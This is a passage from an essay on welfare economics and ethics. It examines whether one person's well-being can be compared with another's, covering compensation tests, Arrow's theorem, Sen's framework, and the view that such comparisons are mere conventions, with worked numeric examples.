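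Two years later, Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its undoing can both pass. Suppose a change of policy affects what Ann and Bob have to eat:

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 2 loaves | 1 cheese |
| New policy | 1 loaf | 2 cheeses |

Ann has two loaves and Bob has one cheese, and each would rather have one loaf and one cheese than two of either. The new policy takes a loaf from Ann and gives Bob a second cheese. Bob could then give Ann one of his cheeses and still have as much as he started with. Ann would have a loaf and a cheese, which she prefers to two loaves. If she gave Bob back a sliver of the cheese, both would be better off than under the old policy, so the change passes the compensation test.

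Now suppose the government proposes to undo the change. Ann would regain a loaf and Bob would lose a cheese. Ann could give Bob a loaf and still have one, as she does under the new policy. Bob would then have a loaf and a cheese, which he prefers to two cheeses. If he gave back a few crumbs, both would be better off than under the new policy, so undoing the change passes the test too. Both changes pass because the two policies supply different goods, and in each case the imagined gift produces a mixture that neither policy provides.

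Scitovsky's solution was to require that a change pass the test and that its reversal fail. This removes the contradiction but leaves the two policies unranked. A deeper problem is that economists who use the test to recommend policies are still comparing people. If Bob does hand over the cheese, the outcome is better by the Pareto criterion and no other test is needed. If he doesn't, Ann is a loaf poorer, and anyone who calls the result an improvement has judged that Bob's gain outweighs her loss. Economists who use the test make this comparison in dollars, so a policy that gives a millionaire $101 and costs a pauper $100 passes.

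### Arrow's theorem and the missing information

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could do better with the same information. A *social welfare function* is a rule that ranks outcomes for a society using information about how each member fares. Arrow's version uses only each person's ranking of the options, because he held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in List).

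Arrow set four conditions for a rule that combines individuals' rankings of options into one social ranking. The rule should produce a complete and consistent ranking, whatever rankings people have. If everyone ranks one option above another, the rule should too. Its ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, not on where they place a third. No one should be a dictator, someone whose preferences between options always prevail over everyone else's. Arrow proved that no rule for two or more people meets all four conditions when there are at least three options.

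Familiar methods fail in different ways. Suppose three voters rank three options as *xyz*, *yzx* and *zxy*, from best to worst. Two voters prefer *x* to *y*, two prefer *y* to *z*, and two prefer *z* to *x*, so majority voting produces a cycle. Awarding 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place avoids the cycle but breaks the third condition. If Ann ranks the options *xyz* and Bob ranks them *yxz*, then *x* and *y* tie on 3 points. If Bob now moves *z* up to second place, *y* leads *x* by 3 points to 2, although both voters still rank *x* and *y* in the same order as before.

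Amartya Sen argued that the real problem was a lack of information. Two imaginary towns illustrate this. In the first, Ann is starving and Bob is comfortable. Policy *x* would feed Ann, while policy *y* would buy Bob a second boat. In the second, Bob is starving and Ann is comfortable. Here *x* would buy Ann a second boat, while *y* would feed Bob. In both towns Ann prefers *x* and Bob prefers *y*, so a rule based only on their rankings must select the same policy in both. If that policy is *x*, Ann is fed in the first town but Bob starves in the second.

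Sen showed that recording how strongly each person prefers one option to another is not enough by itself to avoid Arrow's result. Nebel (2023) explains why in *Ethics without numbers*. Suppose Ann's utilities for *x* and *y* are 5 and 3. On an interval scale, we may multiply all her utilities by 500 and subtract 1,500, which makes them 1,000 and 0. With only two options to consider, we can rescale any preference to any size, and we can do so separately for each person. Only the order of each person's preferences remains, so Arrow's result follows again.

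Adding comparisons between people does help. In Sen's framework, the rule starts from everyone's utilities, and its verdict must stay the same if we change the numbers without changing the information they represent. List summarises what is possible with different kinds of information:

| Information about each person | Comparison between people | Can a rule meet Arrow's conditions? |
|---|---|---|
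| A ranking | None | No |
| An interval scale | None | No |
| A ranking with a dividing line, for instance between good and bad lives | Who is above the line | Yes, by counting the people above it and using one person's ranking to break ties |
| A ranking | Who is better off | Yes, by favouring the worst off |
| An interval scale | Who gains or loses more | Yes, by adding gains and losses |

An example shows why the last two rules need different information. Suppose Ann's happiness is 4 and Bob's is 5 under policy *x*, while Ann's is 2 and Bob's is 10 under policy *y*. The utilitarian rule favours *y*, because the sum is 12 under *y* and 9 under *x*. Priority to the worst off favours *x*, because the lowest level is 4 under *x* and 2 under *y*.

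If we can compare only gains and losses, we may add 20 to both of Ann's numbers. The sum still favours *y* by 3, but Bob now appears worse off than Ann under both policies, so priority to the worst off also favours *y*. If we can compare only levels, we may change the shared scale so that 2, 4, 5 and 10 become 2, 20, 21 and 22. The worst-off person still does better under *x*, but the sum now favours *x* as well, by 41 to 24. A utilitarian therefore needs to be able to compare gains and losses, and someone who gives priority to the worst off needs to be able to compare levels.

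In 1977, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers turned this into an argument about ethics. They assumed that a benefit to one person with no cost to anyone else is an improvement, and that swapping people's positions makes no difference. Under these assumptions, if only gains and losses can be compared between people, adding them up is the only rule that Sen's framework allows. If only levels can be compared, and people unaffected by the choice must not influence the verdict, the rule must give absolute priority to either the worst-off or the best-off person affected.

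### Standing in someone else's place

Comparisons would therefore be very useful, but that is not evidence that anyone can make them. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that we make them by imagining ourselves in other people's positions. An *extended preference* is a preference between, say, being Ann, with her circumstances and tastes, and being Bob, with his. If we didn't also imagine having the other person's tastes, someone who hates opera would conclude that an opera lover with a season ticket is miserable. Harsanyi also used extended preferences in an argument for utilitarianism.

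An observer who takes on all of Ann's tastes can judge how well Ann's life suits Ann. But Ann's tastes only let the observer rank Ann's situations, just as Bob's only let the observer rank Bob's. Neither ranking shows whether Ann in her situation is better off than Bob in his. If the observer decides by his or her own values, another observer with different values may decide differently. Harsanyi suggested using conversion ratios to turn everyone's utilities into a common unit. Critics reply, as Gandjour (2024) explains in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, that such ratios put everyone on a uniform scale without measuring how strong their preferences are. To choose the right ratio, we would already have to know how the two people compare.

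The legal scholar Matthew Adler raised two further problems with extended preferences. The first is that they can express something other than a judgement about well-being. In his example, five people have incomes from $20,000 to $100,000, and an impartial observer doesn't care which of them to be, because the distribution is the same either way. Yet the richest is still better off than the poorest, other things being equal. The second problem is that an observer born in 1980 could not have been born in the first century BC without being a different person, so there is no such position for the observer to imagine occupying.

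Adler instead asks what an observer would want for Ann's or Bob's sake, out of sympathy, without imagining being either of them. This avoids the problem about birth dates, but Gandjour argues that Adler's model, like Harsanyi's, can only rank people by how well off they are. If so, the observer could tell us who is worst off, which is enough for someone who gives priority to that person, but a utilitarian also has to know whether Ann gains more than Bob loses.

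### Evidence from faces and bodies

Harsanyi also had a simpler argument. If two people have similar preferences and react to things in similar ways, he thought there was no good reason to suppose that one of them secretly feels much more than the other. List examines how far this argument goes by imagining that we had better evidence than anyone has now, and could observe all of people's choices, facial expressions, heartbeats and relevant brain activity.

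Ann and Bob each burn a hand. They cry out equally loudly, their pulses rise by 20 beats a minute, and each would make the same choices to avoid another burn. On the simplest theory, each has lost the same amount of well-being, say 10 units. On a rival theory, Ann has lost 10 units and Bob 100, but Bob reacts only a tenth as much to each unit. Both theories predict everything we observe, so the comparison is, in List's terms, *underdetermined* by the evidence.

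To choose between the theories, we have to assume that well-being shows itself in the same way in everyone. List proves that, under this assumption, evidence of how people respond to situations can settle who is better off, and evidence of how they respond to changes can settle who gains more. Benjamin and colleagues made a similar assumption when they used people's ratings of circles to correct the same people's answers about well-being. One can regard the assumption as a truth about human bodies or as Harsanyi's rule against gratuitous hypotheses, or agree with the sceptic that nothing supports it.

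List argues that we can compare people's well-being even if no fact makes the comparisons correct. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. "Rabbit" fits everything the linguist observes, but so does "undetached rabbit part", if the rest of the translation is adjusted to match. Quine thought that no fact settles which is correct, but people still translate successfully. Similarly, we could choose the simplest theory of other people's well-being. Or we could stipulate that rising from a standard level of deprivation to a standard level of plenty counts as the same gain for everyone. This stipulation, together with utilities derived from gambles, would fix a common unit.

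This reply shows that we can have a usable scheme, but not that we ought to act on it. Simplicity makes a theory more credible if there is a fact for the theory to get right. If there is no fact about whether Bob's loss is larger than Ann's, simplicity is a poor reason to make Bob bear his loss. In that case, the stipulation about deprivation is also an ethical premise of the kind Robbins described. Here List comes close to the view that comparisons are agreed conventions.

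The reply is stronger if well-being depends on the body. Ann and Bob have much the same nerves and brains, so a thousandfold difference in what they feel, with no physical difference to explain it, would be very strange. That is a reason to think that people are roughly alike, but it doesn't show that they are exactly alike, and the outward signs can conflict. If Bob's pulse rises more than Ann's but he winces less, we can't assume that both signs reflect well-being in the same way for everyone, and simplicity gives us no reason to drop that assumption for one sign rather than the other.

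### Rough comparisons

Ng defends comparisons by starting with extreme cases. Ng thinks most people would agree that being thrown into boiling water would be at least a hundred times worse for you than a harmless ant's bite would be for someone else. Closer cases are harder to compare, but Ng considers this a practical difficulty that does not make comparison impossible in principle. I. M. D. Little made a related appeal to ordinary speech. A sceptic can answer that we find the extreme case obvious because we already assume that other people are roughly like us, which is the assumption in dispute. Even if we grant that assumption, the example shows only that we can compare harms as unequal as these.

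Sen explored how much could be done with rough comparisons of people's happiness. Pivato (2010) recalls in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that Sen asked whether the emperor Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. The Pareto criterion leaves this question open because Nero gained from the fire while the others lost.

Sen allows a range of exchange rates between people's units and calls a change better only if it raises the total at every rate in the range. In the earlier example of a policy that raises Ann's well-being by 3 and lowers Bob's by 2, the total changes by 3 − 2*r* if a unit on Bob's scale is worth *r* units on Ann's. A complete sceptic allows *r* to be any positive number, and a utilitarian insists on a single value. If we know only that *r* lies between ½ and 2, the total could rise by as much as 2 or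 fall by as much as 1, so we can't tell whether the policy is an improvement. If Ann gains 5 instead of 3, the total rises by at least 1, so the policy is an improvement.

Precise comparisons matter less when many people are affected. Suppose that a million other Romans each lose as many units on their own scales as Nero gains on his. His gain would outweigh their losses only if one of his units were worth more than a million times their average unit. Even if he were a thousand times as sensitive as everybody else, their total loss would still far exceed his gain.

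Pivato argues that people already compare different minds whenever they think about their own past and future. Someone may remember enjoying the piano less as a teenager than they do now, though their tastes and personality have changed a great deal. Someone deciding whether to have therapy or try an addictive drug is choosing between future selves who will want different things. Pivato reasons that if we can make these comparisons, we can probably make some with other people too. He assumes that each person can accurately compare minds similar to their own, and shows how to join these local comparisons into a wider but incomplete ranking.

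But Ann can draw on memories of her own earlier feelings when she makes the comparison, and she has no such memories of Bob's. Even memories of one's own feelings are not very reliable, since patients largely ignored the length of their colonoscopies when recalling them. The sceptic can also ask why the range of exchange rates should stop at 2, or at 1,000. We can use Sen's method to work out what follows from a limit, but not to find the limit itself, so we would have to get that from the kind of evidence that List describes.

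People who accept some limit on comparing happiness can still judge many policies. Pivato's examples are moving wealth from the extremely rich to the desperately poor and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. The method usually cannot settle whether to make a small tax change that affects households with similar incomes.

### Comparisons without numbers

These proposals are all meant to supply comparisons for Sen's framework, but Nebel questions part of the framework itself. If every utility doubles, that could mean that everyone is twice as well off, or that we have halved the unit. Sen noticed that his framework cannot distinguish the two. Because a change of unit should not affect the verdict, the framework requires the verdict to stay the same even when everyone really is twice as well off.

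Nebel therefore replaces the numbers with what they represent, namely how good an outcome is for a person. He calls these degrees of goodness *values*, and describes the relations between them directly:

- If people's levels are comparable, everyone's values belong to one set, and a single ordering runs through all of them.
- If only gains and losses are comparable, each person has a separate set of values, but we can order the intervals between Ann's values together with the intervals between Bob's.
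- If nothing is comparable, each person's values or intervals have their own ordering, with nothing to connect them.

In Nebel's framework, doubling everyone's well-being is a real change in their values, so a moral rule may rank outcomes differently afterwards. Suppose a rule divides each person's well-being by a fixed amount of well-being, λ, and adds up −e^(−ratio) for everyone, which gives extra weight to the worse off. Two people at λ score −0.736 in total, slightly better than one person at half of λ and another at twice λ, who score −0.742. If everyone's well-being is halved, the equal pair scores −1.213 and the unequal pair −1.147, so the rule ranks the unequal pair higher. Sen's framework excludes such a rule even when well-being has a ratio scale. In Nebel's framework the rule is meaningful, and λ resembles a constant in a physical law.

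The same idea gets around Arrow's theorem without comparing people. We choose a reference interval for each person, such as the difference between a hungry day and a well-fed one. We then divide each person's gain or loss by their own interval and add the results. If Ann gains three times her interval and Bob loses twice his, the total is +1. Doubling Bob's numbers does not change the total, because his loss and his interval both double. We have not said that Ann's interval is as large as Bob's, or that either of them is better off.

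Nebel's framework also weakens d'Aspremont and Gevers's argument for adding. They required only that it make no difference which person has which level of happiness. If people's levels are not comparable, then in Nebel's terms this condition rules nothing out, because Ann's levels cannot be swapped with Bob's. To reach the same conclusion, we have to assume instead that equal gains and losses count equally, whoever has them, which is already very nearly utilitarianism.

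The main objection is that somebody has to pick the special amounts. If Bob's reference interval were half as large, his loss would be four times the interval and the total would be −1. Nebel allows that the right choice might be a brute moral fact. He also considers a principle that would rule out all special amounts. Under this principle, two assignments of well-being should lead to the same ranking of outcomes if they differ only in ways that leave every relation among the values intact. One argument for it is that we could never tell which assignment was correct, so we could never know the correct ranking.

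Nebel replies that moral truths may be partly unknowable, and that we sometimes know one outcome is better than another before we know exactly how well off everyone is. He admits that rules without special amounts are simpler, and that some rules that use them are absurd, such as one that picks an arbitrary utility function for each person and adds up the results. The reply is logically fair, because one outcome can be better than another even if we cannot discover that it is. But a government that wants to use the reference intervals has to choose them, and making Bob's interval smaller has the same effect on the decision as declaring that his losses count for more.

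## Is quantitative talk about values only a convention of language?

A government that picks a reference interval for Bob seems to choose the number rather than discover it. Some critics think all talk of amounts in ethics is like this. In their view, we say "more happiness" and "twice as bad" because these phrases are available in our language, and nothing in the world has the amounts they describe.

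A *convention* is a practice that people settle on by agreement or habit when another would have worked as well. Measurement involves many conventions. For example, if we lay a rod of length 2 end to end with a rod of length 3, we add the numbers to get a combined length of 5. But we could instead describe the same rods by giving each one the number 2^*x*, where *x* is its ordinary length. The two rods would then be 4 and 8, and we would multiply to get 32 for the joined rod. *Measurement theory and engineering* gives the general form of this translation and points out that mathematics provides no reason to prefer either system.

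This suggests testing anything that a critic calls "only a convention" by switching to a different convention and seeing what else changes. Critics have applied the phrase to the grammar of comparison, the judgement that a pain outweighs a pleasure, the exchange rate between one person's units and another's, and the numerals themselves. The test gives different results for each. In this section, *utility* represents a person's preferences, except under product utilitarianism, where it represents well-being.

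### Happier, taller, more handsome

The economist I. M. D. Little thought ordinary speech was enough to answer sceptics like Robbins, and *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability* (Narens and Luce, 1983) quotes his argument at length. Everyone agrees that people say things like "A is happier than B", so a sceptic has to hold that these speakers are deluded in thinking they have stated a fact. Little suspected that the sceptic had a vague doubt about whether other minds exist. If Bob's speech and behaviour are good evidence that he has a mind, they are also good evidence of whether he is happy or miserable.

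Little added that such words already compare people. To call Bob habitually miserable must mean that he is more miserable than people usually are, since it cannot mean that he is more miserable than he usually is. Little also thought it was nonsense to suggest that a man who looks and acts wretched, and seems wretched to all his close friends, might be the happiest man alive.

De Jasay (1985), whose draft Little had read, replied in *The State* that "A is happier than B" has the same form as both "A is taller than B", which states a fact, and "A is more handsome than B", which may express a taste. All three sound natural, so we cannot tell from how a sentence sounds whether it states a fact or expresses a taste.

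De Jasay found another ambiguity in the claim that a dollar makes more difference to one person than to another. Suppose a dollar raises a poor man's utility from 2 to 4 and a rich man's from 100 to 104. The poor man's utility doubles while the rich man's rises by only 4%, so in one sense the dollar makes more difference to the poor man. But the rich man gains four units and the poor man gains two. A utilitarian needs to compare the units gained, and many people who agree with the claim may be thinking only of the proportional increase. Comparing proportional increases doesn't even require a common unit, because they are the same whatever unit each person's utility is measured in.

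De Jasay is right about the grammar, but Little also relied on evidence, and the analogy with good looks is weaker there. Two people can agree about every detail of Bob's face and disagree about whether he is handsome without either being mistaken. But if Bob is screaming on the floor and one of them thinks he is enjoying himself, that person is mistaken, even if they agree about everything Bob says and does. Still, Little's contrasts between happy and miserable people, like Ng's boiling water and ant's bite, are too broad to settle whether Ann gains more from a tax cut than Bob loses. De Jasay imagined someone trying to settle such questions trait by trait, as one might compare an apple and a pear by size, sugar and acidity. That person would have to decide how much each trait counts, and de Jasay expected them to go mad or fall back on intuition.

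Linguists have studied what comparatives commit a speaker to. "More coffee" can mean a greater volume or weight of coffee, but not hotter coffee. Roger Schwarzschild explains this by requiring the measure to grow as the portion grows. Pouring two cups together increases the volume and weight but not the temperature. Alexis Wellwood extended this kind of account to verbs and adjectives, so that "happier" also needs a measure that preserves an order among the states it compares.

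On this account, a happy weekend contains more happiness than its Saturday alone. If we square all the numbers we assign to amounts of happiness, the larger amount still gets the larger number. So someone who speaks of "more happiness" is committed to an order, and to the whole exceeding its parts, but not to a unit. Someone who speaks of "twice as much happiness" does assert a ratio. But people also say that one actor is twice as handsome as another, and nobody takes this as evidence that handsomeness has a ratio scale.

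Two nineteenth-century critics thought that we go wrong earlier, by treating differences of quality as differences of quantity. In *Time and Free Will* (1889), the philosopher Henri Bergson asked readers to hold a pin in one hand and press it harder and harder into the other. They would feel a tickle, then a touch, then a prick, then a spreading pain. Bergson thought these were different sensations, and that we describe them as one growing sensation because we feel the first hand pressing harder and attribute that increase to the pain.

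The physiologist Johannes von Kries had argued in 1882 that even when sensations form a series, we cannot compare the sizes of the steps. If a weight on the skin increases from 2 pounds to 3, and another time from 10 to 15, the two changes in sensation occur at different places in the series. Von Kries held that calling them equal means nothing until someone stipulates what "equal" means. This is an objection to units of sensation, and it still allows sensations to be ranked. Bergson's objection is more radical, but people can often rank things that differ in kind. Someone pricked by the pin can say which stage was worst, though it is less clear whether "worst" describes the sensation or only the person's wish to be rid of it.

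### When "greater" means "worse"

Knutsson suspects that people who call some suffering greater than some happiness are partly saying how bad they think the suffering is. He draws on the philosopher James Griffin, who suggested in 1979 that judging some happiness to be barely greater than some unhappiness is often the same as judging that one would now accept the two together. Thomas Hurka imagined an objector with a similar view, who holds that calling a pain more intense than a pleasure only means that the pain is more evil than the pleasure is good.

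Parfit described a climber who puts up with intense cold on a summit to see a sublime view. On his account, the pleasure is greater than the pain if the nature of the two experiences gives the climber reason to have both rather than neither. This makes "greater" an evaluative word, as Knutsson also says. But Parfit believed that such judgements are often true, though very imprecise, while Knutsson sees no plausible factual answer for them to match, at least for large populations and the far future. They could therefore agree about what "greater" means and still disagree about whether such judgements can be true.

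The issue matters to utilitarians because many of them want to establish how much happiness there is before deciding what to do about it. Suppose one person gives a migraine −8 and a pleasant evening +6, and counts pleasure and pain equally. Another gives the migraine −4 and the evening +6, but thinks suffering deserves double weight. Both get a total of −2, and they will agree about every other combination of migraines and evenings. If there is a fact about how large the migraine is, at most one of them has measured it correctly, and they hold different moral theories. But if the number already expresses how bad the migraine is, they differ only in how they write down the same judgment. Knutsson quotes the utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö on a similar problem with theories that give extra weight to the worse off. Tännsjö warns that unless well-being is an empirical notion, the numbers probably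 include that extra weight already.

Tännsjö's solution is to develop Edgeworth's unit by also counting steps that people notice only indirectly, like the step from 2 spoonfuls of sugar to 1.95. Knutsson objects that a person who reports a slight worsening may be evaluating the new state as well as describing it, and that noticing more steps need not mean suffering more. A brain scanner would not solve the problem by itself, because somebody must first decide when the suffering in one brain process counts as twice as great as the happiness in another.

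Knutsson cites Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, as someone who openly accepts this. Tomasik looks at the evidence, assigns numbers that reflect how much he cares, and adds them up. "It's my party, and I'll use the numbers I want to," he says. If he gives an instance of suffering −100, it is partly up to him whether a particular pleasure gets +1, +10 or +100. Knutsson sees some merit in this method because the total may surprise the person who made up the numbers, who then has to reconsider either the numbers or the overall judgement.

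Knutsson's case is strongest for comparisons between pleasure and pain, which seem to have little in common except that we care about both, and weaker for comparisons between two pains of the same kind. In the cold-water experiment, most volunteers chose to repeat the longer trial. If "this trial contained more pain" meant only "I would rather avoid this trial", the longer trial would have contained less pain for them, and they could not have been mistaken about it. But it seems obvious that the additional 30 seconds hurt, whatever they chose.

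Replacing Tomasik's numbers with someone else's can also change an outcome's rating from good to bad, which a change of notation could not do. If the numbers are value judgements, people who assign different ones disagree about values, and calling the numbers conventional would hide that disagreement.

### Agreement without a fact to agree on

Narens and Luce accept that people compare their preferences all the time, and that couples agree more as they get to know each other, but deny that this is evidence of a real common scale. Suppose Adam's utility for an evening at the theatre is 6 and Eve's for a day's sailing is 4, each on a private scale, and they can afford only one of the two. If both leave the numbers unchanged, they agree that the theatre matters more. But if Adam doubles Eve's numbers and Eve halves Adam's, he compares 6 with 8, she compares 3 with 4, and they agree that the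 sailing matters more.

Narens and Luce prove that any order-preserving translation of Eve's numbers will produce perfect agreement, as long as Eve translates Adam's numbers by the reverse rule. If Adam and Eve also ask which combination of outcomes is best for the two of them together, and answer by adding their utilities, the possible translations narrow to those of the form *kx* + *c*. The exchange rate, *k*, is still undetermined.

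Narens and Skyrms (2018), in *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, model how a couple might settle on a rate. We can set each partner's worst outcome at 0 and best at 100. Both partners have an opinion about how many of Adam's units one of Eve's is worth. When they discover that they disagree, perhaps in a conversation about who minds washing the dishes more, each moves towards the other. In one of the paper's examples, Adam closes one eighth of the gap each time and Eve closes two eighths. If Adam starts at 2 and Eve at 1, this happens:

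| | Adam's rate | Eve's rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| After one round | 1.875 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| After two rounds | 1.797 | 1.406 | 0.391 |
| After three rounds | 1.748 | 1.504 | 0.244 |
| Eventually | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 |

Five eighths of the gap remains after each round. Eve always moves twice as far as Adam, so she covers two thirds of the original gap. If their habits were reversed, they would settle at 1.33, and if they always gave way equally, they would settle at 1.5. Narens and Skyrms prove that the couple will reach agreement under any continuous rule that reduces the gap whenever there is one. This requires goodwill, and if both partners exaggerate for strategic reasons, Narens and Skyrms expect "a divorce in the Garden of Eden".

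A couple who settle on 1.67 may believe they have discovered a truth about each other. The model explains how they could come to believe this even if there were no such truth, but it doesn't show that there is none. A couple gradually correcting their mistakes would also converge, and Narens and Skyrms claim only that self-deception remains a viable explanation. Their model still weakens Little's argument, because agreement in daily life is no longer much evidence that there is a fact to agree about.

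Narens and Luce proposed a way to look for the difference, using three people who have compared their utilities in separate pairs. Suppose Adam and Eve agree to multiply her utilities by 2 to convert them to his, and Adam and Susanne agree to multiply his by 2 to convert them to hers. If these rates describe a real common scale, Eve's utilities must be multiplied by 4 to convert them to Susanne's. But Eve and Susanne may have separately settled on 3. Narens and Luce predict that such rates will usually be inconsistent. They mention the familiar experience of introducing two friends who seem bound to get on and watching them quarrel. Narens and Skyrms note that suitable data are hard to find, though they think their model could suggest experiments.

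Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. Inconsistent rates would show that at least one confident couple was wrong, which is a reason to distrust confident couples but not to conclude that no correct rates exist. A field still has a shape even if three surveyors who measure its sides separately get inconsistent answers. Consistent rates might only show that all three people had learned the same convention from their society.

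In *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020), Narens and Skyrms make the bolder claim that "multiple conventions are possible, and none is truer than another". In *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?* (2021), Browning and Veit find it hard to make sense of the idea that there is no truth about how intense one person's experience is compared with another's, whatever our instruments can detect. They expect biology to ground such comparisons, for much the same reason that a thousandfold difference between Ann and Bob seemed strange given their similar nerves.

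Bykvist and Gustafsson (2023), in *The Pursuit of Happiness*, a review of the book of the same title, argue that some comparisons hold under every convention. If I love Marmite and you hate it, I want it more than you do. Now suppose I love Marmite and don't care about margarine, while you hate Marmite and love margarine as much as I love Marmite. Then your preference between the two is stronger than mine, because yours spans the difference between hatred and love, and mine only the difference between indifference and love. So at least some comparisons of differences are true.

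A conventionalist could question the phrase "as much as I like Marmite", which already involves comparing the two of us. But anyone who accepts that comparison, even roughly, has to accept the conclusion about differences. The examples count against the claim that every comparison is a convention, though they don't settle whether Adam and Eve should use a rate of 1.67 or 1.33.

Bykvist and Gustafsson also describe how to get exact rates by comparing kinds of life instead of people. They assume that a kind of life is equally good for anyone who leads it. Suppose a policy improves Ann's life from kind 2 to kind 1 and worsens Bob's from kind 4 to kind 3. If an even chance of life 1 or life 3 is better for a person than an even chance of life 2 or life 4, then Ann gains more than Bob loses. A conventionalist can say that the ranking of lives is a convention too. Bykvist and Gustafsson answer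 that this is a controversial thesis about the nature of value, and that Narens and Skyrms give no argument for it.

### Multiplying instead of adding

In the same book, Narens and Skyrms offer utilitarians another solution, which is to multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. Each person's well-being is measured from a real zero but in an arbitrary unit. The table shows what happens if we divide all of Bob's numbers by ten.

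| | Ann | Bob | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy *x* | 4 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| Policy *y* | 2 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Policy *x*, Bob's unit changed | 4 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Policy *y*, Bob's unit changed | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The change of unit switches the policy with the larger sum from *y* to *x*. But it divides both products by ten, so *x* has the larger product both times. *Product utilitarianism* therefore needs no exchange rate between Ann and Bob.

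Here we keep the same numbers and change only the operation, which produces a different ranking and so a different moral theory. With the rods, we changed the numbers along with the operation, so every fact about the rods stayed the same. When we multiply people's numbers, raising someone from 1 to 2 counts for as much as raising someone else from 50 to 100, since either change doubles the product. In this sense, de Jasay's dollar made more difference to the poor man.

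Narens and Skyrms concede that the method works only if everybody's well-being is positive or everybody's is negative. If Bob is at −2, raising Ann from 3 to 4 lowers the product of their well-being from −6 to −8. The method also cannot compare populations of different sizes. Adding a person with well-being 2 doubles the product, but if the unit is four times as large, the same person has well-being ½ and halves the product.

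Narens and Skyrms do not regard this as a weakness, because it blocks what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives there is a better and much larger one of lives barely worth living. Bykvist and Gustafsson reply that it also blocks the opposite judgement, that some populations of excellent lives are better than a much larger one of lives barely worth living. A product utilitarian also cannot say that a future full of very happy people contains more well-being than one in which the same number of other people are miserable.

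Bykvist and Gustafsson find a further problem when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a gamble will leave Ann and Bob both at 9 or both at 1, with equal chances, while a safe option leaves both at 6. If we multiply their two numbers in each outcome and then average the products, the gamble scores ½ × 81 + ½ × 1 = 41 and the safe option scores 36. By this rule, we should choose the gamble, although each of them can expect 5 on average from it and 6 from the safe option.

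Averaging first gives the right answer here (25 against 36) but goes wrong when one choice follows another. In a second example, a coin determines the outcome, given below as Ann's well-being followed by Bob's:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9, 1 | 1, 9 |
| Plan B | A further choice between 4, 6 and 10, 2 | 2, 10 |

If plan B leads to the further choice, the rule selects 4 and 6, because 24 is more than 20. With that choice, plan B gives Ann an average of 3 and Bob an average of 8, for a product of 24. Plan A gives each of them an average of 5, for a product of 25, so the rule recommends plan A. But choosing plan B and then 10 and 2 would have left both better off than plan A, whichever way the coin fell. Product utilitarians avoid the problem of exchange rates, but they have to accept recommendations that are worse for everybody.

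### Numbers as notation

Other defenders of moral arithmetic agree that we invent the numbers and see no harm in it. Luce, in *Inherent individual differences in utility*, stresses that a utility function belongs to the scientist who studies a person's choices, not to the person who makes them. The scientist constructs the numbers to represent facts about behaviour. On this view, it is no objection that people don't find numbers when they look into their own minds.

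*The Repugnant Lifespan Conclusion*, a blog post, led to an argument about whether this defence works in ethics. The post begins with a choice between Alice living happily for 80 years and Alice and Bob both living equally happily for 79. The second seems better. But if we keep adding people and shortening everyone's life a little, we end up with an enormous number of people who each live for a minute. One reader blamed this result on the attempt to turn ethics into arithmetic. Another answered that arithmetic is "just writing down how we compare things", and that we can't stop comparing things.

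The second reader is right about this example. Each step only requires us to say which of two outcomes is better. If every step is an improvement, and anything better than an improvement is itself an improvement, we reach the crowd without measuring value in numbers. Refusing to add values therefore doesn't avoid the crowd. Someone who rejects it has to reject one of the steps or the way they are linked.

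But the defence fails if our comparisons are incomplete, as the first reader went on to suggest. Suppose outcome B is better than outcome A, and C is not better than, worse than or equal to either of them. We can give A the number 1 and B the number 2, but any single number for C would imply a comparison that we haven't made. At 1.5, C would be better than A and worse than B, at 2 it would equal B, and at 3 it would be better than both.

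Even a complete ranking of outcomes would not justify adding them, because their order does not determine how they combine. The philosopher Brian Ellis held that only convenience stops us from choosing another way to combine lengths. For example, we could place two rods at right angles and measure the distance between their free ends, so that rods of length 3 and 4 combine to make 5. The dissertation *Alternative Scales for Extensive Measurement* argues against Ellis that, on certain theories of measurement, each quantity has only one way of combining, because we tell quantities apart by how they combine. Whoever is right, choosing how to combine lengths is different from choosing symbols, since two rods laid at right angles do not reach as far as the same rods laid in line.

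Bentham thought that different people's happiness does not combine. In a manuscript passage at the head of Binmore's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009), he wrote that one man's happiness will never be another's, and that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". But he still assumed that happiness could be added, because he thought political reasoning could not do without the assumption. Binmore reports that Bentham called it a "fictitious postulatum". Bentham considered it no more fictitious than the assumption of equal chances in the mathematics of probability.

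Twenty apples and twenty pears do make forty pieces of fruit, which is a useful total for someone who has to give forty children one each. The sum makes sense if apples and pears are interchangeable for the purpose, so a utilitarian has to explain in what respect Ann's happiness and Bob's are interchangeable. A gambler who assumes that the faces of a die are equally likely can test this by rolling it a thousand times, but nobody has a similar test for whether Ann's unit of happiness equals Bob's. The need to make political decisions is a reason to adopt some assumption about their units, but it doesn't favor any particular one.

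### Who washes the dishes

To see what depends on that choice, suppose washing the dishes is a burden of 3 units on Adam's scale and 2 units on Eve's, and they agree that whoever minds less should do it. The table shows both burdens on a common scale.

| What the couple change | Adam's cost | Eve's cost | Who washes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (exchange rate 1.67) | 3 | 3.33 | Adam |
| They halve the common unit | 6 | 6.67 | Adam |
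| They replace every cost *x* with 2^*x* | 8 | 10.1 | Adam |
| They use an exchange rate of 1.33 | 3 | 2.67 | Eve |

Halving the common unit is a pure convention. So is replacing *x* with 2^*x*, provided that the couple then multiply instead of adding when they total the burdens of several evenings. Neither change affects anybody. But the couple cannot decide by agreement whether Adam would rather wash the dishes than clean the oven, since that depends on Adam.

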